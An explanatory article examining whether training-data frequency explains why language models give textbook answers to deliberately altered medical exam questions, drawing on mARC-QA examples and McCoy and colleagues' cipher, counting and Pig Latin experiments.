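# Training-data frequency as an explanation for textbook answers to altered questions in language models

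## What the frequency explanation claims

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reached human-level accuracy on standard medical exam questions. They do worse when someone rewrites a question so that one stated fact rules out the usual answer, and they often give that answer anyway. According to the frequency explanation, the standard question and its answer appear so often in the training text that the model gives the familiar answer regardless of what the new fact implies. This explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them.

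### A patient without a brain

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) presented mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions they wrote in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Five physicians averaged 66 per cent, and the best models scored about 50 per cent. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) later recorded a mean of 37 per cent on the same test across 61 models, many of them small.

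One question concerns a lethargic 40-year-old with an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome". He has no brain, not even a brainstem, and no eyes or limbs. He is on life support and takes aspirin and the anti-clotting drug warfarin. His EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The test-taker must pick the best immediate step from five: a CT scan to rule out bleeding inside the skull, an MRI scan to rule out a stroke, another EEG, more medical history, or fresh frozen plasma with vitamin K to reverse the warfarin.

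The correct answer is to obtain more history. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the plasma and vitamin K. Its written justification, printed in Kim and colleagues' February 2025 preprint, links the two drugs to a high risk of bleeding, and the lethargy and abnormal EEG to a possible haemorrhage in the skull. But the man has no brain, so he cannot bleed into it, and his EEG would be expected to be abnormal.

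Kim and colleagues made the question absurd on purpose. They concede that no doctor is likely to meet such a patient, but they wanted to find out how models fail. Three terms describe what they found. A *textbook case* is a problem as teaching texts and exams usually present it, together with its standard answer. Here, it is the patient on an anticoagulant who becomes drowsy and may have a brain bleed. An *altered case* is a textbook case with one or more facts changed so that the standard answer is wrong. *Answer override* means giving the textbook answer to an altered case even though the question states the changed fact. The question must state that fact because a model without it could reasonably guess the usual diagnosis.

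Less outlandish alterations work the same way. In another question from the set, nursing-home staff notice that a man's pupils differ, and the hospital calls a stroke alert. The man has a glass eye, so the correct answer is to send him home. The question appears in *ptb marc*, a copy of the test on the Hugging Face website.

### Next-word prediction and the probability of an answer

A language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "I wrote a". A good model assigns a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle".

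The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that start out random. During training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words at each position in many passages, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable after the same beginning. This is called *next-word prediction*, or autoregression. To write an answer, the model selects a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

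*Pretraining*, the first and by far the longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word in large text collections. *Post-training* refers to the later stages that shape how the model answers, for instance by adjusting it towards responses that people prefer. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside because they conjectured that pretraining does more to form the model. This is a reasonable starting point, but the models that doctors and lawyers consult have gone through both, and post-training may have weakened or strengthened a tendency that pretraining created.

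What does it mean for a model to assign a probability to a whole answer? Write *q* for the question and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the words of the answer. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of everything before it:

P(answer | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the word "brain" has a probability of 0.5 after a question, and "bleed" has a probability of 0.8 after "brain". The answer "brain bleed" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) used this kind of calculation in *Memory vs. Context?* to compare two rival answers. Their prompts state something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. The calculation shows whether "Warsaw" or "London" is the more probable continuation.

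Such a probability measures how likely a string of words is, not how strongly the medical evidence supports a diagnosis, although a well-trained model's probabilities will often track the evidence. It also depends on what the model has already written. Kim and colleagues prompted their models to produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate steps before the final answer, so the familiar pattern could appear in an early step ("this patient is at high risk of bleeding") and make the familiar treatment probable from there on.

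### The four links

Kim and colleagues suggest that training on next-word prediction inclines models towards completions that are common in their training text, and they cite McCoy and colleagues for the idea. They offer it as an interpretation of their results. Taken apart, it is a chain of four links:

1. Textbook cases and their answers are common in the training text, far more so than altered versions of them.
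2. Training turns this frequency into probability, so that the textbook answer becomes a likely continuation of anything that resembles the textbook case.
3. When the model answers an altered case, this probability outweighs the changed fact.
4. This process accounts for the errors that models make on altered professional questions.

The explanation can fail at any step. A case may be common online but have little effect on a particular model. A familiar answer may start out probable, but a clearly stated fact in the question may still lead the model to choose a different one. Even if experiments with simple puzzles showed that the mechanism is real, it might explain only a few of the mistakes that models make in medicine or law.

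### Three frequencies

The word "frequency" in this argument can refer to three different quantities, which need not favour the same answer.

One kind of frequency is how often the answer appears in text, whatever the question. It determines the *output probability*, which is how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. McCoy and colleagues note that the number 30 is much more frequent in ordinary text than 29, and in one of their examples GPT-4, a leading model at the time, miscounted a list whose correct total was 29. In the missing-brain question, however, this kind of frequency does not obviously favour the wrong option, because "obtain additional history" is a stock phrase in clinical writing and is probably more common than "give fresh frozen plasma and vitamin K".

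The frequency of the pairing is how often an answer follows a particular kind of case, such as how often a text that describes a drowsy patient on warfarin goes on to mention a brain bleed. It can be high even when the answer is rare in general. Kim and colleagues refer to this frequency when they describe "anticoagulant" as a cue and "brain bleed" as its stereotyped completion, and the frequency explanation of answer override relies on it most.

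Finally, *task frequency* is how often examples of a kind of task appear in the training text. McCoy and colleagues compared two ciphers. Rot-13, which puzzle forums use to hide spoilers, moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Rot-12 moves each letter twelve places, and hardly anyone uses it. The two are equally difficult, but GPT-4 was far better at decoding rot-13. Exam questions are also a kind of task, and Kim and colleagues note that the usual medical tests seldom include answers that defer a decision until more information comes in. A model might therefore pass over "obtain additional history" because it is rarely the right answer to an exam question, even if the association between warfarin and bleeding had no effect on the model's choice.

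Researchers can separate the frequency of specific content from the frequency of a question format by inventing the content. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues had language models generate textbooks and exam questions about the Glianorex, a fictional organ. A model that had not been trained on this material could not recall the answers to the Glianorex cases, but the multiple-choice medical format was still familiar.

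### What would count for or against each link

Counting passages in the training text would show whether textbook cases are common there. Finding many passages that pair warfarin and drowsiness with a brain bleed, and hardly any in which a stated fact rules out the bleed, would support the claim. If the cases that provoke answer override turned out to be rare in the training text, the explanation would fail. Kim and colleagues report no such count. They relied on physicians' expertise to choose familiar cues, and they acknowledge that the selection was not systematic. Few people would dispute the physicians' judgement about anticoagulants and brain bleeds, but it is less secure for other questions. Companies often keep their training text private, so outsiders have to rely on word counts from public sources.

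The number of times a text appears in training data does not by itself show what a model has learned. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes this point about MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions that includes professional law. The questions are easy to find online, but that does not prove that a model has memorised them. The follow-up test reworded 100 questions without changing the answer or the knowledge required, and checked whether accuracy fell. A more direct test of the frequency explanation would use unaltered cases and a model with public training data. If the explanation is right, the probability of the textbook answer should rise with the number of times the case and answer occur together in that data. If the probability stayed flat, the claimed link between frequency and probability would be wrong. If it rose with frequency after pretraining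 but not after post-training, the effect would be real but irrelevant to the models people use.

Testing the claim that probability outweighs the changed fact requires comparing the same question with and without that fact. Suppose that without the fact, the textbook answer is 50 times as probable as the correct one, and that with it, the ratio drops to 5. The fact has had an effect, but probability has outweighed it because the textbook answer is still more probable. If the ratio stayed at 50, the fact would have had no effect, and the fault might lie in how the model processes the sentence. If frequency is the cause, models should also give the textbook answer more often when the textbook case is more common. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar relation in 17 of 31 models, which fell back on the memorised capital more often for countries with common names. The relation was absent in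 Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that a model with enough training may store even rare facts firmly, or that their word counts may have been a poor stand-in for its training text.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a further test, which varies how familiar altered versions of well-known puzzles look. On a subset of 64 problems, every model did better when the altered puzzle was also given a new setting and wording unlike the original's. An inability to reason would not explain this improvement, unless the new wording also made the problems easier. The result also counts against explaining these failures by how much a prompt differs from the training text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists among the causes of error. A puzzle in a new setting is, if anything, further from the training text than an altered puzzle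 in the old wording, yet the models did better on it. The errors therefore seem to come more from a question's resemblance to a common one than from its rarity.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what individual models had memorised. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine recent models, all without extended reasoning, solved 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of every genuine riddle and checked how closely it could reproduce the rest. Models had higher odds of solving riddles they had memorised more closely (an odds ratio of 1.43), but lower odds of solving the altered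 versions of those riddles (0.76).

The frequency explanation predicts that reversal, and a general weakness at riddles would not produce it. But it is still a correlation, and being able to recite a riddle is only indirect evidence of how often it occurred in training. The errors are also ambiguous. In 90.8 per cent of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model looked for a trick where there was none. A model could do that without recalling the answer to the particular riddle, because riddles in general call for tricks. That would be an effect of task frequency.

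Even if this effect were well established, we would not know how many professional errors it explains. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports answers to linguistics puzzles that contradict the modified examples in the question. Such answers could come from memorising the published solution, from patterns in well-documented languages, or from both, and the study does not separate these causes. In medicine, errors could also come from failed inference. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes models that failed at clinical inference although they had the relevant knowledge. A model that cannot infer "no brain bleed" from "no brain" could get the missing-brain question wrong however rare the textbook case was. Separating this explanation from frequency would require altered cases of equal difficulty whose textbook originals differ in frequency. The frequency explanation would gain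 support if models gave the textbook answer more often when the original was common, and lose support if the rates were equal.

Scores on mARC-QA cannot settle this. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether the questions measure fixation on familiar patterns, as intended, and some wrong answers have other causes. One question concerns a boy with no left arm and only part of his right one, whose blood pressure reading looks dangerously low. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, got it wrong, and its reasoning shows that the mistake came from the false idea that blood pressure can be taken on the forehead. In the online copy, seven of the questions are also close variants of the missing-brain question, with the patient on warfarin and aspirin each time, so a model that fails all seven may have made the same mistake each time.

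## How next-word training can favour a familiar answer

Training optimises next-word prediction, which almost directly makes frequent pairings of case and answer probable. This alone does not explain why a probable answer should override a fact stated in the question. McCoy and colleagues offer a separate argument for that, based on Bayes' rule, which works only if the model's estimates contain errors of a particular kind.

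### What training minimises

Training turns the probability that the model gave to the actual next word into a penalty, called the loss, by taking minus its logarithm. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 1 costs nothing, a word with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over a text of *T* words as small as possible. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the formula, which in words is:

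average loss = (1/*T*) × the sum, over all *T* positions, of −log P(next word | preceding words)

The preceding words always come from the real text, even where the model would have predicted something else.

Suppose the training text contains 100 descriptions of a drowsy patient on warfarin that the model does not distinguish, and 99 of them go on to mention a brain bleed. If the model gives the brain bleed a probability *p*, its average loss is 0.99 × −log *p* + 0.01 × −log(1 − *p*). The loss is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.056 at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 0.999 it rises again to 0.070, because the single exception adds much more to the loss. The objective therefore favours probabilities that match the frequency of the pairing over ones that exaggerate the common answer.

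Real case descriptions are never identical, so the explanation holds only if training on one wording also makes the answer more likely after other wordings. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested this on OLMo, a model with public training data. They resumed training partly trained versions, adding passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They then tracked the log probability of a short phrase that completed each test sentence. The test sentences repeated a sentence from the passage, paraphrased it, or combined several sentences.

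Each time the model trained on a passage, the log probability of the right phrase jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The gains accumulated over ten exposures. The jump was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combined statement. When the researchers reworded the passage at every exposure, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared. Textbook cases probably resemble these reworded passages, since many authors describe the same clinical picture in their own words.

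Chang and colleagues hypothesise that if a model forgets a fact before seeing it again, the gains from each exposure never add up, however long training lasts. A standard pairing of drug and complication would easily recur often enough to avoid this, while a case with an unusual exception might not. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 in OLMo between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall. *LMEnt* (2025) concludes, however, that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets, and that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

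### Prior and likelihood

McCoy and colleagues start from a model that has to find the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule rewrites the probability in question:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The output that maximises P(output | input) also maximises P(input | output) × P(output), because P(input) is the same for every candidate output. The factor P(output) is the *prior*, the probability of the answer before the question is taken into account. The factor P(input | output) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the question given that answer.

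When several outputs fit the input to some degree, the prior rightly helps to choose among them. A deterministic task, however, has only one correct output. For example, a message in a known cipher has only one decoding. Every other sentence has a likelihood of zero, and zero times any prior is still zero, so it should not matter whether the decoded sentence is common or strange.

The true likelihood of a wrong decoding is zero, so an error in a model's estimate can only raise it. McCoy and colleagues argue that models' likelihoods are imperfect and that wrong outputs therefore get small values above zero. Suppose a model estimates that a wrong decoding fits the coded message a thousandth as well as the right one. If the wrong sentence is 5,000 times as common in ordinary text, it comes out five times as probable. If the model cannot interpret the cipher at all, every sentence fits about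 equally well and the result depends only on the prior. This would explain why GPT-4 once decoded a message into a famous line from *Hamlet*. The cipher and counting experiments supported the prediction in models from 2023 and 2024, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found a weaker version of the effect in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

This version of the argument does not yet reach altered professional cases, because P(output) reflects how common an answer is in text of every kind, while the frequency explanation relies mainly on how often it follows a particular kind of case. To express that, divide the question into the familiar case *c* and the changed fact *f*. Bayes' rule still holds if *c* stays fixed:

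P(answer | *c*, *f*) is proportional to P(*f* | answer, *c*) × P(answer | *c*)

The prior is the probability of the answer given the familiar case without the changed fact. It reflects how often that case and answer appear together in the training data. The likelihood is the probability that a text about this case, with this answer, would mention the changed fact.

### An altered case in numbers

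The nursing-home resident's pupils differ because he has a glass eye. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that texts about unequal pupils and a stroke alert lead to the textbook answer, treating the case as a possible stroke, 99 times as often as they lead to sending the patient home. The prior odds for the textbook answer are then 99 to 1. Multiplying them by the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the odds after the model has taken the glass eye into account.

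If a text that mentions a glass eye fits the textbook answer 0.001 times as well as the correct one, the odds in favour of the textbook answer fall from 99 to 1 to 99 × 0.001 = 0.099 to 1. Its probability is then 0.099 / 1.099, or about 9 per cent. If the model's estimate of this ratio is 0.02 instead, the odds are 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 to 1, a probability of 66 per cent. The textbook answer is then still the more likely one, even though the mention of the glass eye has cut its odds fiftyfold.

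The same misjudgement does less harm when the textbook case is less dominant, as these probabilities of the textbook answer show:

| Prior odds for the textbook answer | Likelihood ratio 0.02 | Likelihood ratio 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 15% | 1% |
| 99 to 1 | 66% | 9% |
| 999 to 1 | 95% | 50% |

In the 0.02 column, the model misjudges the fact to the same degree in every row, but it gets the less familiar case right and the more familiar ones wrong, as the frequency explanation predicts. The last cell fits that explanation less well, because the textbook answer still has an even chance there even though the model's likelihood ratio is correct.

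When the textbook answer has a probability of 66 per cent, the system's output depends on how it selects words. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, and sampling, which draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Between two option letters, greedy decoding would give the textbook answer every time, and plain sampling would give it about two times in three. A setting called temperature adjusts the choice between these extremes. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 1.98 to 1 become 3.9 to 1, or 80 per cent. McCoy and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which the system always gives the more probable answer, however small the difference. With prior odds of 99 to 1, the two answers are equally probable at a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, so a small error near that value can reverse the answer.

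### Why rare cases make the estimates noisier

McCoy and colleagues attribute the errors in the likelihood to a shortage of examples. When a kind of task appears less often in the training text, the model has fewer examples from which to estimate the relevant statistics, so its estimates are less precise.

In an altered case, a model may have trained on thousands of stroke descriptions, which is ample evidence that they hardly ever mention glass eyes, but it has seen too few texts in which unequal pupils turn out to be harmless. Suppose one in ten of these harmless cases mentions a glass eye. A model that has seen only ten of them has a 35 per cent chance of having seen no mention of a glass eye, and so of having no direct evidence that this detail favours sending the patient home. With a thousand, it would expect to see about a hundred mentions. Adding more ordinary stroke cases doesn't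 supply the missing evidence, and if it raises the prior odds of stroke, the lack of that evidence matters more.

Correcting the mistake also does little to reduce the training loss. Imagine 100,000 texts about unequal pupils, of which 99,000 give the textbook answer and 1,000 give the correct answer for a glass eye. About 10 of the texts with the textbook answer mention a glass eye, as do about 100 of the others, which gives the likelihood ratio of 0.001. On those 110 texts, a model that puts 66 per cent on the textbook answer has an average loss of 1.03 at the point where the answer begins, against 0.30 for a model that puts 9 per cent on it. Averaged over all 100,000 texts, the improvement is less than 0.001.

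The training algorithm partly determines how much a small share of the loss hinders learning. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that plain gradient descent is slow to learn rare words. Adam, a variant of which was used to train OLMo, does much better, and the paper proves that a related method is insensitive to word frequency in a simplified setting. But a better algorithm cannot supply examples missing from the text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on documents with updated facts learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities, and some facts were not learned by any model.

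*Why Language Models Hallucinate* contains a more exact result about rarity for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data could reveal. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This bound does not carry over to altered cases, because a model may be able to infer the answer from facts it learned separately. For example, a model that has learned that a glass eye does not react to light, and that doctors check the pupils for signs of brain damage, has what it needs to answer correctly even if the combination never appeared in its training text.

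Much therefore depends on how well a model generalises. McCoy and colleagues expect neural networks to handle new inputs to a familiar task fairly well and new tasks less well, so they predict that the rarity of a question's wording will matter less than the rarity of the task or of the answer. An altered case could count as either a new input or a new task. On their argument, a model should have little trouble if the case is the familiar task of diagnosis with an unusual detail, but much more if the task is to notice that the usual diagnosis no longer applies, which exam questions seldom require.

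### The argument needs an estimation error

Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, including those of a flawless predictor, so rewriting P(output | input) as a product cannot show that a predictor is biased. In the glass-eye example, a predictor with accurate estimates would use the changed fact and put only 9 per cent on the textbook answer, because the likelihood would correct for the strong prior. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the related point that a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of training data.

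For this explanation to work, errors in the model's estimate must also tend to favour the textbook answer. In a cipher they do, because a likelihood of zero can only be overestimated. In the glass-eye case the estimate can be wrong either way. If the model puts the ratio twentyfold too high, at 0.02, the textbook answer rises from 9 to 66 per cent. If it puts the ratio twentyfold too low, at 0.00005, the textbook answer falls to 0.5 per cent. The average of the two is 33 per cent, so even balanced errors favour the textbook answer here, though with a much larger prior they could have the opposite effect. The tendency towards the textbook answer would be stronger if a network with too few examples fell back on the average for similar cases. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about how networks learn and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

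The derivation describes the problem a model has to solve, not what goes on inside the model. In their 2023 preprint, McCoy and colleagues state that they do not claim that language models actually compute a likelihood and a prior. They expect a model's behaviour to resemble that of a system that did. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents their work as an example of this kind of "computational-level" analysis. Finding no separate prior inside a network would not refute the argument, and errors that fit the formula do not show that a prior caused them.

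A recent experiment suggests that the weakness may lie in how models respond to evidence. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of labelled positions that mostly followed a simple rule, with a few labels that broke it. They compared predictions after pairs of sequences that the simple rule explained equally well, but that differed in their evidence for a more complex rule. Measured in log odds, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters shifted their predictions by only 0.09 to 0.43 of the amount Bayes' rule requires. A low prior for the complex rule could not by itself explain this.

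In the glass-eye example, the changed fact should divide the odds by 1,000. A model that made 43 per cent of that shift in log-odds would divide them by about 20, leaving the textbook answer with a probability of 84 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the task was artificial and the models were small. But it shows that a model can keep giving a familiar answer because it adjusts too little for new evidence. Researchers who see only the final answer could mistake this for an unusually strong prior.

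The argument is also not specific to autoregression. McCoy and colleagues grant that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to task frequency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise derives language models' errors from fitting a probability distribution to text, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. If this is right, a model trained to fill in blanks in the same medical texts should have much the same trouble with altered cases. Frequency effects in an experiment would then be evidence of the influence of training data and the limits of statistical learning, but would not show that next-word prediction in particular was responsible.

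### When an odd fact looks like a slip

Even a perfect predictor could give the textbook answer to an altered case, because people make mistakes when they write and a model that predicts their text accurately has to allow for those mistakes.

Psychologists describe a similar process in human readers. Faced with "the mother gave the candle the daughter", people often understand that the mother gave the candle *to* the daughter, as *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) recounts. The reader combines two judgements: how probable the intended message was, and how easily it could have turned into the sentence on the page. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* writes this as

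P(intended | perceived) is proportional to P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

which has the same form as the formula of McCoy and colleagues. Language models sometimes read such sentences in the same way: *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports it for ChatGPT, and *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) for several newer models that had a second task to do at the same time.

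Suppose an altered case differs from the textbook version by a single "not", and one writer in a thousand adds or drops that word by accident. If the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the textbook answer, and the word always appears when the correct answer applies, the result is the 50 per cent in the last cell of the table. Slips are then about as common in the training text as deliberate changes of this kind. Half of the texts with this wording would continue with the textbook answer, because their writers had the textbook case in mind. The predictor's estimate is accurate, but it still fails the person who changed the fact on purpose and wants an answer to the question as written.

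This account works best for small alterations, such as a missing word or a changed digit. It works much less well for the missing-brain question, which states the changed fact in several ways, as a writer would not do by accident. If a text contained two independent statements, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a slip, the chance that both were slips would be one in a million, and prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the familiar question would fall to about 0.001 to 1.

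## Experiments on probability and accuracy in simple tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on small puzzles, such as reversing a list of words or decoding a message. Each puzzle has one correct answer, and the researchers could make that answer common or rare while keeping the task the same, which is seldom possible with questions about real patients.

### Eleven tasks with one right answer

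The study appeared in October 2024 and covered five models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five are post-trained chat models, so any effect found in them persists after post-training. The eleven tasks were swapping articles, reversing word lists, counting, forming acronyms, computing a linear function, multiplying, sorting, two kinds of cipher, Pig Latin, and giving the birthdays of public figures.

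Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works for every input. If a model's accuracy depends on how common the task or the answer is, the model is not simply following that procedure. The researchers also wanted tasks on which models make mistakes, so that they could study what makes errors more frequent.

To vary output probability, the researchers took ordinary sentences from Global Voices, a news service, and made two less likely versions of each. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then, with the words shuffled, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The probabilities are estimates from GPT-2, an older language model, not counts of how often each string of words was written. The researchers did use counts for task frequency, which they took from C4 and the Pile, two public text collections that stood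 in for the companies' private training data.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was 97 per cent for ordinary sentences and 53 per cent for unlikely ones. Across five tasks and five models, output probability had a statistically significant effect in all cases except Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got nothing right, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

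The largest gap came from a task in which the model receives a sentence such as "In box the I saw key a" and has to swap each article with the word before it. GPT-4 scored 83 per cent when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 2 per cent when it was a jumble. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the swap leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so an unlikely answer comes with an unlikely input. In the 2023 preprint, McCoy and colleagues could not statistically separate the effects of the two, though further experiments suggested that the unlikely answer was the main cause.

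The counting task allowed accuracy to be compared with actual word frequencies. The models counted lists of 1 to 100 words, and their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write especially often. Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so accuracy would rise with frequency even if frequency had no effect of its own. But GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with the number's frequency (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with its size (0.70), and the same was true of every other model except Llama 3. The preprint also compared unusually common numbers with their immediate neighbours, which keeps the average size equal, and accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers.

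GPT-4 answered "30" both when asked to count a list of 29 letters and when asked to count a list of 30. The correct answer may have been partly luck, because a model that tends to answer with round numbers will sometimes be right about a list of 30 without having counted it properly. The same bias can therefore cause both high accuracy on common answers and low accuracy on rare ones, and this applies equally to textbook cases in medicine.

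### Common tasks and rare ones

Of the 25 possible letter shifts, the most common in C4 are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious example to give, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Rot-13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as rot-12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of the three common shifts and less than 3 per cent with any other. According to the preprint, it scored 82 per cent at a shift of 1 and 76 per cent at a shift of 3, but 2 per cent at a shift of 2. A model that had learned to move letters along the alphabet would be unlikely to succeed at 1 and 3 but fail at 2.

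Frequency explains only part of these results. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4. Claude 3 did well on several rare shifts, but its accuracy still peaked at 13, which suggests that it used a more general method and was still affected by frequency.

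In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and measured how much probability each model put on every possible Caesar-cipher shift. Since no shift fits a random string better than another, an unbiased model would give every shift the same probability. None of the three did, and their preferences differed. Google's Gemma 3 4B concentrated its probability on a single shift, which might reflect the traditional shift of 3 or how often small numbers are the answers to questions of any kind. The experiment shows that a model can prefer some shifts when it has no evidence, but it doesn't show that this preference would outweigh the evidence in a readable message.

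Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because its variants range from common to rare. It moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray", but the variants differ in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions that add "way" to these words, 46 that add "ay", 26 that add "yay", 8 that add "hay" and none that add "say". For example, "and" becomes "andway" or "anday", while most other words are the same in every variant. GPT-4 translated 42 per cent of sentences correctly into the most common variant and 23 per cent into a rare one. Accuracy broadly followed the counts, though these are small. When the models translated back into English, the variant had a significant effect only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

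The preprint gives GPT-4's accuracy for several other pairs:

| Common task | Rare task | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig Latin, adding "ay" | An invented version, adding "uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Acronym from first letters | Acronym from second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse order | 80% | 32% |

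The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. To check whether the gap in the last row arises because sorting backwards is harder in general, McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers. References to alphabetical order appear in C4 about 150 times as often as references to its reverse, but the two directions for numbers appear about equally often (21,562 times for ascending order and 31,378 for descending). GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on numbers in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. A general difficulty with sorting backwards would have lowered the descending score too.

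A low score on a rare task can reflect both mistakes that resemble answer override, in which the common answer displaces the right one, and other errors. In the Pig Latin examples, GPT-4 used the familiar form "inay" for the word "in" where the instructions required "inyay" or "inhay", which resembles override. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, which matches neither the correct result, 490.2, nor the 622.4 that the Fahrenheit formula would have given.

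### "Chanted" and "changed"

In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues predicted which wrong answer the models would give. They took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a grammatical but unexpected word at most two letter edits away. For example, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it". They then encoded the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them.

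When the correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It also turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". Both models returned the original, expected sentence more often than the correct one, and this held when the researchers looked only at the altered word and ignored other mistakes.

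Of these tests, this one is the closest to answer override. The ordinary sentence corresponds to the textbook case, "chanted" to the altered fact, and "changed" to the textbook answer. The encoded message does contain the altered fact, since "chanted" is "punagrq" in rot-13, while "changed" would be "punatrq". GPT-4's mistakes fell disproportionately on the word a reader would expect, whereas if it were just bad at decoding, they should have been scattered over many wrong words.

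The experiment also involves how often words appear together. "Changed" is more likely here because of the words around it, not just because it is more common in general. Another set of errors shows the influence of context more clearly. For a message shifted by two letters, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision". "Decryption" is a much rarer word, but the instructions had been about ciphers.

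The match should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. "Chanted" and "changed" differ by only one letter, so a slight error in reading the code can produce the expected word. The altered word may also look like a typo. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had to repeat a sentence with a typo often fixed it, and they present their own test as evidence about a strategy rather than as a failure. Misreading the letter and correcting a supposed typo produce the same sentence, so this test cannot distinguish them. The tendency also had exceptions. GPT-4 once kept the phrase "our mail challenge", where "main" would have been the natural word, and made its mistake elsewhere in the sentence.

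### Why unusual questions did less harm

Altered questions are unusual text, so a model might fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. McCoy and colleagues tested this by giving models English sentences to encode and varying the input probability, which is the probability of the text given to the model. GPT-4 encoded 21 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly in rot-13 and 11 per cent of unlikely ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4's accuracy in reversing words, Pig Latin or acronyms.

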